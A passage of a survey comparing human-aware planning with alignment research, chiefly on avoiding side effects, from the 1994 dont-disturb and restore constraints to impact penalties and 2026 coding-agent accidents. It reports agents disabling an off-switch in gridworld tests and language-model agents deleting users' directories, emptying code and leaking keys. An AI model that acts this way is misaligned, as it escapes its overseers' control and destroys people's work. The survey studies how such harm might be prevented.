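# Human-aware planning and deep learning alignment: which ideas crossed between them and which did not

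## Two research communities and the terms they use

Human-aware planning and AI alignment both address the problem that an automated agent can follow its instructions exactly and still do something that people did not want, did not expect or cannot understand. Human-aware planning is a branch of symbolic planning, the study of how to find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, given an explicit model of what each action requires and changes. A human-aware planner also considers what a person believes about the agent. Alignment is the effort to make an AI system pursue what its users or developers intend. It became a research agenda within machine learning around 2016, and most of it now concerns large neural networks, especially language models.

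The two fields study many of the same problems but share few researchers. Planning researchers published a formal treatment of unwanted side effects in 1994, more than twenty years before machine-learning researchers added the problem to their research agenda. Comparing their work requires a few formal concepts from each field.

### A planning problem in STRIPS

STRIPS takes its name from a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built at the Stanford Research Institute around 1970. The planner is long obsolete, but its notation survives. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a book-length account of human-aware planning, use it throughout and write a planning problem as

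M = ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩.

F is a set of fluents, which are named facts about the world, such as "the door is open", that actions can make true or false. A state is the set of fluents that are true, and any fluent missing from the set is false. A is the set of actions, I is the initial state, G is the set of fluents that must be true at the end, and C assigns each action a positive cost.

Every action a comes with a list of preconditions, pre(a), a list of fluents it makes true, adds(a), and a list of fluents it makes false, dels(a). The agent can execute a in state s only if pre(a) ⊆ s, and the next state is then

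(s \ dels(a)) ∪ adds(a).

A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if running it from I ends in a state that satisfies G, and optimal if no valid plan has a lower cost.

Subbarao Kambhampati's slides for the February 2018 talk *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* include a robot domain small enough to work through by hand. The robot has an arm and a torso that it can lower. In the original domain it also carries a block, but without the block only three actions remain.

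| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| tuck | none | arm-tucked, crouched | nothing |
| crouch | none | crouched | nothing |
| move | at-A, arm-tucked, crouched | at-B | at-A |

The robot starts at A with its arm out, so I = {at-A}. The goal is {at-B}, and every action costs 1. The robot cannot move yet because two of the three preconditions are false. Tucking the arm changes the state to {at-A, arm-tucked, crouched}. The robot can then move, which changes the state to {at-B, arm-tucked, crouched}. This state contains the goal, so the plan ⟨tuck, move⟩ is valid and has a cost of 2. The plan ⟨crouch, tuck, move⟩ is also valid but has a cost of 3. No single action reaches B, so the two-step plan is optimal.

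The goal specifies only one of the four fluents, so no final arm position counts as better than another. A planner will flip any unspecified fluent if doing so lowers the plan's cost. This is harmless when the fluent describes an arm's position, but it can be harmful when the fluent describes whether a vase is intact. However, people can inspect the model to see why the plan includes each action. For example, the table shows that tuck supplies two preconditions of move.

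### From plans to policies

STRIPS leaves out chance. A Markov decision process, the standard formalism of reinforcement learning, puts it in. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Since the agent cannot know in advance where its actions will land it, a fixed sequence of them no longer suffices. The solution is a policy π, a rule that gives an action for every state the agent may be in. The value of a policy from state s is the discounted reward it can expect to collect:

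V^π(s) = E[ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, π(s_t)) ], starting from s_0 = s.

An optimal policy has the highest value attainable from every state.

If the robot's wheels slip, so that move fails one time in ten and leaves the robot where it was, the plan ⟨tuck, move⟩ reaches B only 90 per cent of the time. The policy "if the arm is out, tuck; if you are tucked and still at A, move" keeps trying until the robot reaches B, which takes 1 + 1/0.9, or about 2.1, actions on average. If the wheels never slip and costs are treated as negative rewards, this is the original planning problem again. A STRIPS problem is a Markov decision process in which every action has exactly one outcome, written in a compact notation. Thirty fluents fit on a page but define more than a billion states. The mathematics alone therefore does not separate the two fields.

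The larger change comes when the policy is a trained network. In deep reinforcement learning, nobody gives the agent T. The agent tries actions and collects reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights θ of a neural network so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The network takes in an observation, such as a camera image, and returns a probability for each action, π_θ(a | s). A learned policy is a policy stored in the weights of a trained network, with no action model written by people. A robot with such a policy may well tuck its arm before it drives off, but nobody has written down that move requires arm-tucked, or even that arm-tucked is something to track. The goal is no easier to look up, since it entered only through the rewards during training. A language model that writes text is also a learned policy. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next word or fragment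 of a word.

The word "model" causes confusion because planning researchers use it to mean the description of actions, starting state and goal, while machine-learning researchers usually mean the network itself. The symbols M^R and M^R_h, which are central to human-aware planning, refer to models in the planning sense.

### The agent's model and the human's model of it

M^R is the model the agent plans with (the R stands for robot, though the agent may be pure software). M^R_h is the human's model of the agent, meaning what a person believes M^R to be. Kambhampati's slides show both models for the robot with the arm. The person watching knows that the robot can drive but not that its arm and torso are restricted. In that person's model, move requires only at-A, and tuck adds arm-tucked but not crouched.

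Under M^R_h, the person's model of the robot, the best plan is ⟨move⟩, with a cost of 1. The robot tucks its arm first, which looks to the person like a pointless extra step. But this plan is optimal under the robot's own model, M^R, and the robot could not execute the plan the person expected. Sreedharan and colleagues call M^R an executable model and M^R_h a model of expectation, and note that a person may expect an agent to do something it cannot do.

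Their framework has two further models, M^H for the person's own goals and abilities and M^H_r for the agent's estimate of them. *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, defines a human-aware planning problem as the triple ⟨M^R, M^H_r, M^R_h⟩. Earlier work on human-robot teams had already used M^H_r to help a person or keep out of the way, but M^R_h was newer.

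It is also the less reliable of the two. A robot cannot observe a person's beliefs directly, so it plans with an estimate of M^R_h. Chakraborti and colleagues use one symbol for the belief and the estimate because the estimate is all the robot has. In their favourite test case, a robot searches a damaged building on behalf of a commander outside, and it has a decent estimate because both start with the same map. Debris then blocks the shortest route, and the robot finds out first, so the commander's M^R_h is still the old map. The robot can clear the debris and come by the expected route, or take another route and report the blockage. Without a shared starting point, it would have to learn the person's beliefs from past interactions or use an incomplete guess.

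Alignment research has mostly worked with a different unknown, what the person wants. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a game in which the human and robot share a reward that only the human knows, so the robot has to work it out. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made the game faster to solve by exploiting the human's full information. Human-aware planning starts with people who lack full information. A person can be quite clear about the goal but badly wrong about the robot, and M^R_h represents that mistaken view.

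### The planning side, 1994 to 2026

People took part in automated planning long before anyone spoke of human-aware planning, mostly as helpers. Kambhampati (2020), in the printed version of the 2018 talk, cites a 1994 position paper by James Allen on mixed-initiative planning, in which a person and a program build a plan together. Kambhampati criticizes much of the work from that period for using humans as a crutch for weak planners. The humans had to be AI-aware, and might, for instance, rearrange the program's search queue by hand. Also in 1994, Barbara Grosz gave a presidential address on collaborative systems at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society.

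Papers on explaining plans to people appeared occasionally. Sohrabi, Baier and McIlraith published one on preferred explanations at AAAI in 2011, and Seegebarth and colleagues published another at ICAPS, the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling, in 2012. Chakraborti and colleagues later criticized such work as a soliloquy because it explained a plan in terms of the planner's own model and assumed the listener shared that model.

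Papers began to appear close together in 2017, partly in response to a large explainable AI programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, which concentrated on machine learning. That year Zhang and colleagues published on explicability, the closeness of an agent's behaviour to what an observer expects, and Chakraborti and colleagues published on explanation as the correction of M^R_h. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) named the wider field, which studies how to explain the plans and decisions of planning systems to their users. It also listed questions that a planner should be able to answer, from "Why did you do that?" to "Why do I need to replan at this point?" Fox and colleagues, all at King's College London, thought planners started with an advantage over deep networks because their models explicitly specify what can be done and their algorithms are transparent,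 at least to programmers.

A demonstration by Fox and colleagues suggests that having an explicit model gave planning researchers only a small advantage in producing explanations. A planner had sent one of two rovers, Rover0, to take a rock sample. To find out why Rover1 could not have done it, Fox and colleagues deleted Rover0's action and ran the planner again. The new plan took 63 time units instead of 53, which partly answered the question. But it gave every task to Rover1, and two more rounds of changing the problem and replanning did not satisfactorily explain why. The reason was in the problem specification. Rover0 could not reach the soil site, and Rover1 had the only usable camera. The model contained the explanation, but extracting it in a form a user would want was still a research problem.

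Kambhampati, who works at Arizona State University and was president of AAAI from 2016 to 2018, gave the presidential address in New Orleans in February 2018. It was the most public statement of the programme up to then. In it, Kambhampati challenged researchers to build agents that model the mental states of the people they work with, recognise those people's desires and intentions, offer help unprompted, behave explicably, explain decisions on demand and earn trust. Kambhampati also raised problems that engineers tend to skip. Somebody has to acquire the human models. Researchers have to test their systems on people instead of deciding among themselves what people will like. An agent that can correct a person's beliefs can also corrupt them. For example, a personal assistant might tell its user white lies about food for the user's own good.

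The address mentioned the safety debate but did not engage with it. Kambhampati remarked that much was being written about delaying doomsday, and that AI researchers had a responsibility to design agents that would get along with people. The printed version's reference list contains 32 works but none of the alignment papers of 2016 and 2017. On one slide, however, Kambhampati wrote that planning researchers were moving from complete causal models towards shallow learned ones, and machine-learning researchers from uninterpretable models towards causal ones, so "we might meet in the middle!"

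The first workshop devoted to explainable planning met at ICAPS in Delft on 25 June 2018. Its organisers were Susanne Biundo of Ulm, Pat Langley of Auckland, Daniele Magazzeni of King's College London and David Smith, formerly of NASA. The programme, *EXplainable AI Planning* (ICAPS, 2018), lists thirteen papers. In the abstract of his invited talk, David Aha of the US Naval Research Laboratory noted that all eleven projects in DARPA's explainable AI programme focused on machine learning, and said DARPA might as well have called it XML, for explainable machine learning. The second workshop met in Berkeley in July 2019 (ICAPS, 2019). By the July 2023 meeting in Prague, the organisers had renamed the workshop Human-Aware and Explainable Planning (ICAPS, *HAXP*, 2023).

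The HAXP workshop in Dublin on 28 June 2026 includes reinforcement learning and large language models in its scope, and two of its nine accepted papers are about language models (ICAPS, *HAXP*, 2026). The main conference has moved in the same direction, with a track on human-aware planning that accepts reinforcement-learning papers (ICAPS, 2026).

The human-aware planning community has been fairly small. Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State, which included Tathagata Chakraborti, Sarath Sreedharan and Anagha Kulkarni, produced a large share of the work described here. It published at ICAPS, AAAI and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), and at robotics conferences such as ICRA and HRI. The US Office of Naval Research provided much of its funding.

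### The alignment side, 2016 to 2026

Two 2016 papers did much to set the machine-learning agenda. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five research problems about accidents, one of which was avoiding side effects, and framed them for reinforcement learning and supervised learning. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues (2016) introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning at NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, with support from the new Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and from DARPA. The two communities were never sealed off from each other. When Chakraborti and colleagues define a classical planning problem, they cite the textbook Stuart Russell wrote with Norvig.

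The method that came to dominate arrived in 2017. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, wanted to train agents on tasks for which nobody could write down a good reward. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) breaks their procedure into three processes that run side by side. The current policy acts and produces recordings of its behaviour, while ordinary reinforcement learning improves it. A person looks at pairs of short clips from those recordings and picks the better one. Supervised learning then fits a reward function r̂ to the choices, on the assumption that the chance of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

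P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(Σ r̂ over clip 1) / [exp(Σ r̂ over clip 1) + exp(Σ r̂ over clip 2)].

The policy is then trained with the improved r̂ as its reward. Human judgement was affordable, since 5,000 comparisons took roughly five hours, or about $36 at the US minimum wage.

In the planners' terms, the method learns something about what the person wants but does not represent M^R_h. It records which clip the person chose, not what the person thought the agent was doing in it.

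In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues based a research programme on learned rewards. Researchers then applied the method to text. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used human comparisons to train a language model to write summaries, and in 2022 OpenAI used them to train language models to follow instructions, which led to ChatGPT. By 2023, a paper such as *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* could cite work on Atari games and instruction-following chatbots as one literature. Alignment researchers worked at Berkeley and a few other universities, and increasingly at the companies that built the systems: OpenAI, Google DeepMind and, from 2021, Anthropic. They published at NeurIPS and other machine-learning conferences, and very often as preprints.

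AAAI, the society whose president had called for human-aware AI, has since created special conference tracks for both communities. The track on human-AI collaboration has run since 2018. AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment* (2024) announced one on alignment for the 2025 meeting in Philadelphia. The alignment track's chairs included Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author of the 2016 game paper, and researchers from Anthropic and Mila, the Montréal institute. The track continues at the February 2027 meeting, for which AAAI (2026) offers authors 22 alignment keywords. These include "Human-AI Interaction" and "Interpretability", but none mentions planning. Authors have to choose between the alignment track and the main one because AAAI does not transfer papers between them.

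## Avoiding side effects: from the safe planner of 1994 to learned agents

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, proposed a way to stop planners from doing damage by changing conditions that a goal leaves unspecified. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's science fiction, in which robots must put human safety above their orders. Weld and Etzioni's own examples are more mundane. In one, a construction robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. In another, a softbot (a software robot) told to bring disk use below 90 per cent deletes irreplaceable LaTeX documents without copying them to tape.

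Weld and Etzioni preferred a planner that accepts any plan that reaches the goal and breaks no rules. They decided against giving the agent a utility function that ranks the possible states of the world, because the planner would then have to look for the best plan, which in the worst case means examining every possible plan. Their rules come in two kinds, dont-disturb and restore.

### Safe plans and tidy plans

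A dont-disturb constraint contains a logical sentence C that the agent must not make false. The one that protects the documents is

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file)).

The variable f stands for anything, so the constraint covers every file. Each one must either have a copy on tape or go on existing. For the formal definition, let W₀ describe the world at the start and W_j the world after the j-th action. A sequence of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every way θ of filling in the variables of C,

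if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then W_j ⊨ Cθ.

The symbol ⊨ means that the description on the left makes the sentence on the right true. Any instance of C that holds at the start must therefore hold after every step, but the agent need not repair instances that were already false. Suppose C is the condition that all of a user's files are read-protected. If one of them is readable when the agent starts, the agent can leave it readable. This exemption keeps the constraints from contradicting each other. An agent that does nothing satisfies all of them, so users can add any number without checking that they are consistent. For ordinary constraints, which oblige the agent to make C true, that check is undecidable.

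Some rules only need to hold at the end. A softbot that searches old mail has to uncompress the files first, and the user just wants them compressed again afterwards. For this Weld and Etzioni introduced restore(C). With G as the user's goal and W_n as the final state, the definition is

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then W_n ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ.

The second half of the condition exempts changes that the goal itself requires.

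Weld and Etzioni call an agent safe if it respects every dont-disturb constraint, and tidy if it respects every restore constraint. Following Asimov, they rank safety above the user's goal, so a softbot that can only free disk space by deleting valuable documents should refuse. Tidiness ranks below the goal, because a user presumably still wants an order obeyed even if it will leave one file uncompressed.

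### The violation test and the four repairs

The planner in the paper works backwards from the goal, adding actions that achieve whatever is still missing. Before it adds an action, it checks each of the action's effects E against each constraint C. The function violation(E, C) returns the condition under which E would make C false. For example, violation(¬P, P ∨ Q) = ¬Q, because making P false breaks "P or Q" only when Q is false too. If the answer is anything other than False, the planner has to choose one of four repairs:

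- Disavow: E was already true in the initial state, so the planner can add the action.
- Confront: E happens only under some condition S. The planner adds the action along with a new subgoal, that S be false when the action runs.
- Evade: The planner adds the action and arranges for the violation condition to be false after the action has run.
- Refuse: The planner drops the action and backtracks to look for another way.

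In the disk example, the planner considers the UNIX command rm paper.tex, which has the effect ¬isa(paper.tex, file). The violation test returns ¬written.to.tape(paper.tex), so deleting the paper breaks the constraint if the paper has no copy on tape. The planner cannot disavow the threat because the paper exists at the start. It cannot confront the threat either, because rm deletes the file unconditionally. It can evade the threat by archiving the paper before deleting it, or it can refuse and look for something else to delete.

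Each call to the test is fast, taking time proportional to e × c, where e is the number of facts the action changes and c is the length of the constraint. The effect on the whole search is harder to predict. Refusals prune the search, which can speed it up, but they can also make the planner search much deeper for a safe plan, or even keep it from halting.

For tidiness, the planner first finds a safe plan and then adds clean-up goals for whatever the plan has disturbed. It drops any clean-up goal it cannot achieve and tries the next. Clean-up actions go through the same test, since wiping a counter may drop crumbs on a clean floor. However, the planner commits to a plan before it checks what mess the plan will make. If two actions would both reach the goal and only one makes a mess that cannot be cleaned up, the planner may pick that one. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in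 the cases they tried, and they suggest this is because most actions in software and kitchens are easy to reverse.

All of this rests on three strong assumptions: the agent has complete and correct knowledge of the initial state, nothing else changes the world, and every action has predictable effects that its description lists in full. Weld and Etzioni considered weakening the first two the most important open problem. They also had no good way to handle trade-offs, and gave the example of deciding how many eggs to break for an omelette.

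### From named constraints to a general penalty

Amodei and colleagues posed much the same problem for reinforcement learning in 2016, using the example of a robot that knocks over a vase in its way. They do not mention Weld and Etzioni in their section on side effects. They discuss the 1994 paper in a single sentence near the end, in a list of earlier calls for safety research, where they write that it "focuses mainly on classical planning".

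Amodei and colleagues also had a different concern, which was the many things a robot might wreck that nobody could list in full, such as electrical sockets and walls. A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can give the agent a negative reward for breaking it, much as a user of the 1994 planner would write a constraint. To cover everything else, they suggested penalising change to the environment in general.

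The difficulty is defining "change". If the penalty is the distance between the current state and the initial one, the agent will try to stop people from changing anything. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered comparing the current state with what would have happened if the agent had been passive. But passivity is hard to define for a robot carrying a heavy box. The penalty also depends on how the designer represents the state, since a spinning fan can count as either constant or constantly changing.

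Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, turned these suggestions into a formula. They thought constraints too inflexible for the job, and their example was an omelette, apparently by coincidence, since they do not cite Weld and Etzioni. A rule against irreversible change would forbid breaking the eggs no matter how much the user wanted the omelette. With a penalty, a large enough reward can outweigh the damage. At each step their agent receives

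r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}),

where s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

Their measure of deviation counts lost options. The reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x is 1 if the agent is already there, less if the trip takes many steps, and 0 if the agent can never get there. Relative reachability is the average loss across all states:

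d_RR(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0).

A room with ten places to stand and two vases, each either whole or broken, has 40 possible states. If the number of steps does not matter, a robot with both vases whole can reach all 40, because it can always break them later. After it breaks one, it can reach only 20, so the penalty is 0.5. After it breaks both, it can reach only 10, and the penalty is 0.75. A simpler measure, based only on whether the robot can still get back to the baseline, would give the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so once the robot had broken one vase, breaking the other would add no penalty.

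The choice of baseline caused more problems. Krakovna and colleagues built small gridworlds, which are mazes of a few dozen squares, to show how some baselines fail. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the sushi off the belt to stop the person eating it, because eating is irreversible. In another, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. The stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment, avoided both problems.

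The stepwise baseline came from a rival method. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with attainable rewards. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions R_1, …, R_N that have nothing to do with its task. Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect under R_i if it took action a now and then did its best. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

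Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

and the agent maximises R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s), where Scale(s) is the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅). The idea is that breaking expensive equipment gets in the way of many different objectives, probably including the one the designer should have written down. The auxiliary rewards can even be random. Turner and colleagues normally used 30, but five were enough.

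Because the penalty uses an absolute value, it applies to gaining abilities as well as losing them. This matters if people are about to switch the agent off, since disabling the off-switch raises what the agent can achieve under almost any reward, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing so.

Turner and colleagues tested this on five gridworlds. The table shows which agents got the best outcome in each. It includes the first version of relative reachability, which used the never-acted baseline and counted only losses.

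| Agent | Does not wedge a crate in a corner | Does not bump into a person | Leaves the off-switch alone | Does not put the rescued vase back | Does not block a moving pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, with planning | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Attainable utility, without a model | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Q-learning, no penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |

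The agent with the perfect score looked nine steps ahead using a perfect model of the gridworld, so it was not purely learned. The version that learned everything from experience disabled the off-switch, because the consequences appear only after two steps and a one-step comparison misses most of them. Krakovna and colleagues also used a perfect simulator to work out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

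### SafeLife and the limits of penalties

A year later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried the method on neural networks in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. They used SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns, and the side-effect score measures how much it disturbs green patterns that its reward ignores. The game has billions of states, so random rewards over states were no longer practical. Instead, they trained a small network to compress what the agent saw into a single number, and used that number as the only auxiliary reward.

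The results were good but uneven. On the hardest task, in which new cells appear at random, the agent caused 39 per cent as many side effects as an agent trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, and earned 11 per cent more reward. On another task it caused only a quarter fewer side effects than the PPO agent. On a third it caused 63 per cent as many but earned less reward. When Turner and colleagues set the penalty weight too high, the agent stopped moving. In the main comparison they tested the agents on the levels used for training, so the results give little evidence of how well the penalty would work on new ones.

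*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) listed problems that remained unsolved. Doing nothing is a poor baseline for an agent driving a car on a highway. In a chaotic environment, almost any action changes a great deal, so the agent either freezes or ignores the penalty. The penalties also measure the size of a change regardless of whether anyone minds it.

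Lindner and colleagues point out that some offsetting is desirable. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. With the stepwise baseline, extended to count delayed effects, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door and gains nothing by closing it. With the never-acted baseline, the agent has a reason to close the door, but it also has a reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt. They concluded that the field needed a new baseline.

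Restore constraints handle both cases. Closing the door is an ordinary clean-up goal. Putting the vase back would undo the goal of the task, so the clause G ⊨ ¬Cθ exempts the agent from doing it. The planner can check this because the goal is a sentence in the same vocabulary as the constraints. A reward function that gives a reward when the vase leaves the belt contains no such sentence for the planner to compare with the constraints.

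The penalty approach is still in use. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts Turner's formula to language-model agents by replacing the Q-values with scores from other models that monitor the agent.

### The problem returns to planning

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues brought the problem back to symbolic planning in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022). Inspired by the reinforcement-learning papers, they set out to introduce the problem to planners, and wrote that incomplete objectives seemed to be an overlooked topic in classical planning. They did not cite Weld and Etzioni, who had published on this topic at the same conference 28 years earlier.

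Planning researchers may have neglected side effects because they usually write a model by hand for one task, and often leave out the symbols needed to describe a side effect. A planner cannot represent a broken vase if no fluent refers to vases. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) adds that the model and the goal tend to fit when the same person writes both. If a program learns the model from data, the person who sets the goal may not know which fluents exist. But a learned model may also have a much larger vocabulary, which could allow the planner to detect side effects that the user never thought of.

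The simplest of their definitions counts changed fluents. Let δ(I, π) be the state after plan π runs from the initial state I. A fluent f is a fluent side effect if it is true in δ(I, π) but was not true in I and is not part of the goal G. If f was true in I and is false afterwards, then ¬f is a fluent side effect. For the robot in the previous section, the fluent side effects of the plan ⟨tuck, move⟩ are arm-tucked, crouched and ¬at-A. The count is crude, because it includes ¬at-A even though the robot cannot get to B without leaving A.

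A planner that minimises this count does roughly what the 1994 planner would do with a restore constraint on every fluent. Its one advantage is that it considers side effects while choosing the plan instead of undoing them afterwards.

Klassen and colleagues were more interested in harm to others. Turner's and Krakovna's agents protect their own future options, which is not always enough. A tall robot that leaves a tool on a high shelf can still reach it, but a shorter one cannot. So Klassen and colleagues defined two more kinds of side effect:

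- A plan has a goal side effect on an agent if that agent could reach some goal before the plan and cannot reach it afterwards by any means.
- A plan has a policy side effect on an agent if the agent could reach the goal by following a particular policy before the plan and cannot do so by that policy afterwards.

Each score is the total weight of the goals, or goal-policy pairs, that the plan ruins. If each goal's weight is the probability that it will come up next, minimising the goal score minimises the chance of obstructing whoever acts next.

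Their main example is a leaky robot truck on its way to a factory. The truck covers every square it touches in oil, which animals cannot cross. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck drives straight to the factory, it blocks all three goals, so the goal score is 3. The truck can clean up to three squares. If it cleans the right ones, the beaver can reach the tree and the raccoon can reach the fountain. Only the wood is still out of reach, so the goal score falls to 1. The policy score of this plan is 2, because the raccoon can no longer take its planned route and has to find another.

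To find such plans, Klassen and colleagues translated the problem into ordinary planning with action costs. For fluent side effects, the new problem adds an action that ends the real plan. The planner must then check off every fluent outside the goal, at a cost of 0 if the fluent has not changed and 1 if it has. The lowest-cost plan therefore has the fewest side effects. For goal side effects, the planner saves a copy of the final state, lets each of the other agents try to reach its goal, and restores the saved state after each attempt.

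They ran this on twelve small problems from four domains. In one problem from the truck domain, a planner that ignored side effects changed 17 fluents and blocked all three animal goals. Minimising fluent changes reduced the number to 13 but still blocked all three goals, which suggests that the amount of change is a poor measure of harm. Minimising goal side effects blocked one goal in this problem and none in the other eleven.

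Avoiding side effects made planning slower. In the truck domain, planning took 38 seconds instead of half a second. In a storage problem, tripling the number of objects by adding ones irrelevant to the task raised the time for minimising fluent changes from 7 seconds to 163, not counting the translation.

The idea of protecting other agents' options then moved to reinforcement learning. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, applied it to what people believe. Their robot learns to cook in a kitchen that a person will use next, and its final reward includes the value the person can expect to get from the kitchen, given what the person has seen. Without this term, the robot put all the dishes in the nearest cupboard, and a person who looked only in the usual place did not find them. It also drove over a wet-floor sign, and the next person slipped. With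 the term, the robot put things back where the person expected them and went around the sign. The beliefs here are about the kitchen, not the robot, so they are not quite M^R_h. Klassen and colleagues also wrote the possible human policies by hand, which would be much harder outside a toy kitchen.

### What a learned policy lacks

The 1994 test needs a planner that considers actions one by one and a full list of each action's effects, in the same vocabulary as the constraints. Klassen's planning methods need these and a list of what other agents can do and might want, none of which comes with a learned policy.

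Relative reachability needs a way to tell states apart and a simulator for the world in which the agent did nothing, but it does not need named fluents. Its exact form compares every state with every other, which Krakovna and colleagues considered intractable beyond gridworlds. Attainable utility preservation could be made to work in SafeLife because it needs the least, only an action that counts as doing nothing and some auxiliary rewards that the agent can learn to pursue.

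A penalty during training gives a weaker result than the 1994 planner, which guarantees, if its model is correct, that its plan will not break the constraint. The penalty only makes some behaviour less likely, and people have to run the agent to find out how much less.

### The 1994 constraints and a deleted home directory

Language-model agents now run commands on people's files, as the softbot did, and they sometimes cause the same kind of accident. Tom's Hardware reported one in August 2026 in *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*. The agent, running on an Anthropic model, mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup, deleted it to undo an error, and responded "Sorry, typo".

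If "tape" means any backup, dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file)) would have saved the files, provided the agent had a correct description of the disk. The planner could not disavow the threat, because the files existed at the start, and could not confront it, because the deletion was unconditional. The agent would have had to finish backing up the files first, or refuse. This would hold even though the deletion was a clean-up step, since tidiness ranks below safety.

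But the planner applies the test to its own description of the disk. Suppose the agent wrongly believed that the directory held temporary copies it had just made. It would conclude that these files did not exist when it got its orders, so ¬isa(f, file) was true of them in the initial state. The planner could then disavow the threat and delete all the developer's files in the directory without violating the constraint. Weld and Etzioni ruled this out by assuming that the agent knows the initial state correctly.

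A second case from 2026 shows how a different assumption can fail, namely that an action's description lists everything the action changes. SC Media UK reported the case in *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. TechRadar, in *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*, attributed the deletion to Anthropic's Claude Code and described it as alleged. A junction is a folder that links to another folder, so a command that deletes the junction can also delete the other folder's contents. If the action's description omits the files in the linked folder, the violation test returns False for them even when the command deletes them.

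Mistakes like this seem to be common. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 incidents and exploits and concludes that neither users nor agents can reliably recognise what a command will do to the file system. The operating system could do the check instead, since it has to identify each file before deleting it. It could block the deletion of any file without a backup, so neither users nor agents would need to predict which files a command will delete.

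Even so, this constraint would miss most of the damage. Deletions made up 39 per cent of the 207 cases, while 44 per cent were writes, such as replacing source code with stubs or cutting files to zero bytes. A file that an agent has emptied still exists, so isa(f, file) stays true. *What Breaks When LLMs Code* (2026) describes an agent that deleted 3,421 lines of working code and destroyed 23 days of work. A user could add a constraint on file contents, and then another for the 17 per cent of cases in which agents leaked passwords or keys, but this would produce the kind of list that Amodei and colleagues objected to.

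Asking an agent for a tidy result can lead it to cause harm. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, attributes 22.9 per cent of the harms it classifies to requests for a "clean", "tidy" or "minimal" result, which led agents to delete things. By contrast, Weld and Etzioni's tidy agent would have put everything back where it was.

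## Behaviour that an observer expects or can read

An agent that avoids every side effect can still confuse the people around it. The robot that tucks its arm before driving off does no harm, but it seems to be wasting time to someone who knows nothing about the arm. Planning researchers distinguish three properties of observed behaviour. Explicability is how close the behaviour is to what the observer expects. Legibility is how quickly it reveals the agent's goal. Predictability is how well an observer who has seen the start of a plan can foresee the rest.

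These terms come from several research groups, and their meanings overlapped and sometimes conflicted, so *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) set out a taxonomy. "Predictable" causes the most confusion. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defines both properties mathematically and calls motion predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. Planning researchers call this property explicability and use "predictable" for the narrower idea above.

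### Three formulas and one grid

Suppose a person expects a certain set of plans, usually the optimal ones under M^R_h. Sreedharan and colleagues define the explicability of a plan π by its distance to the nearest of them:

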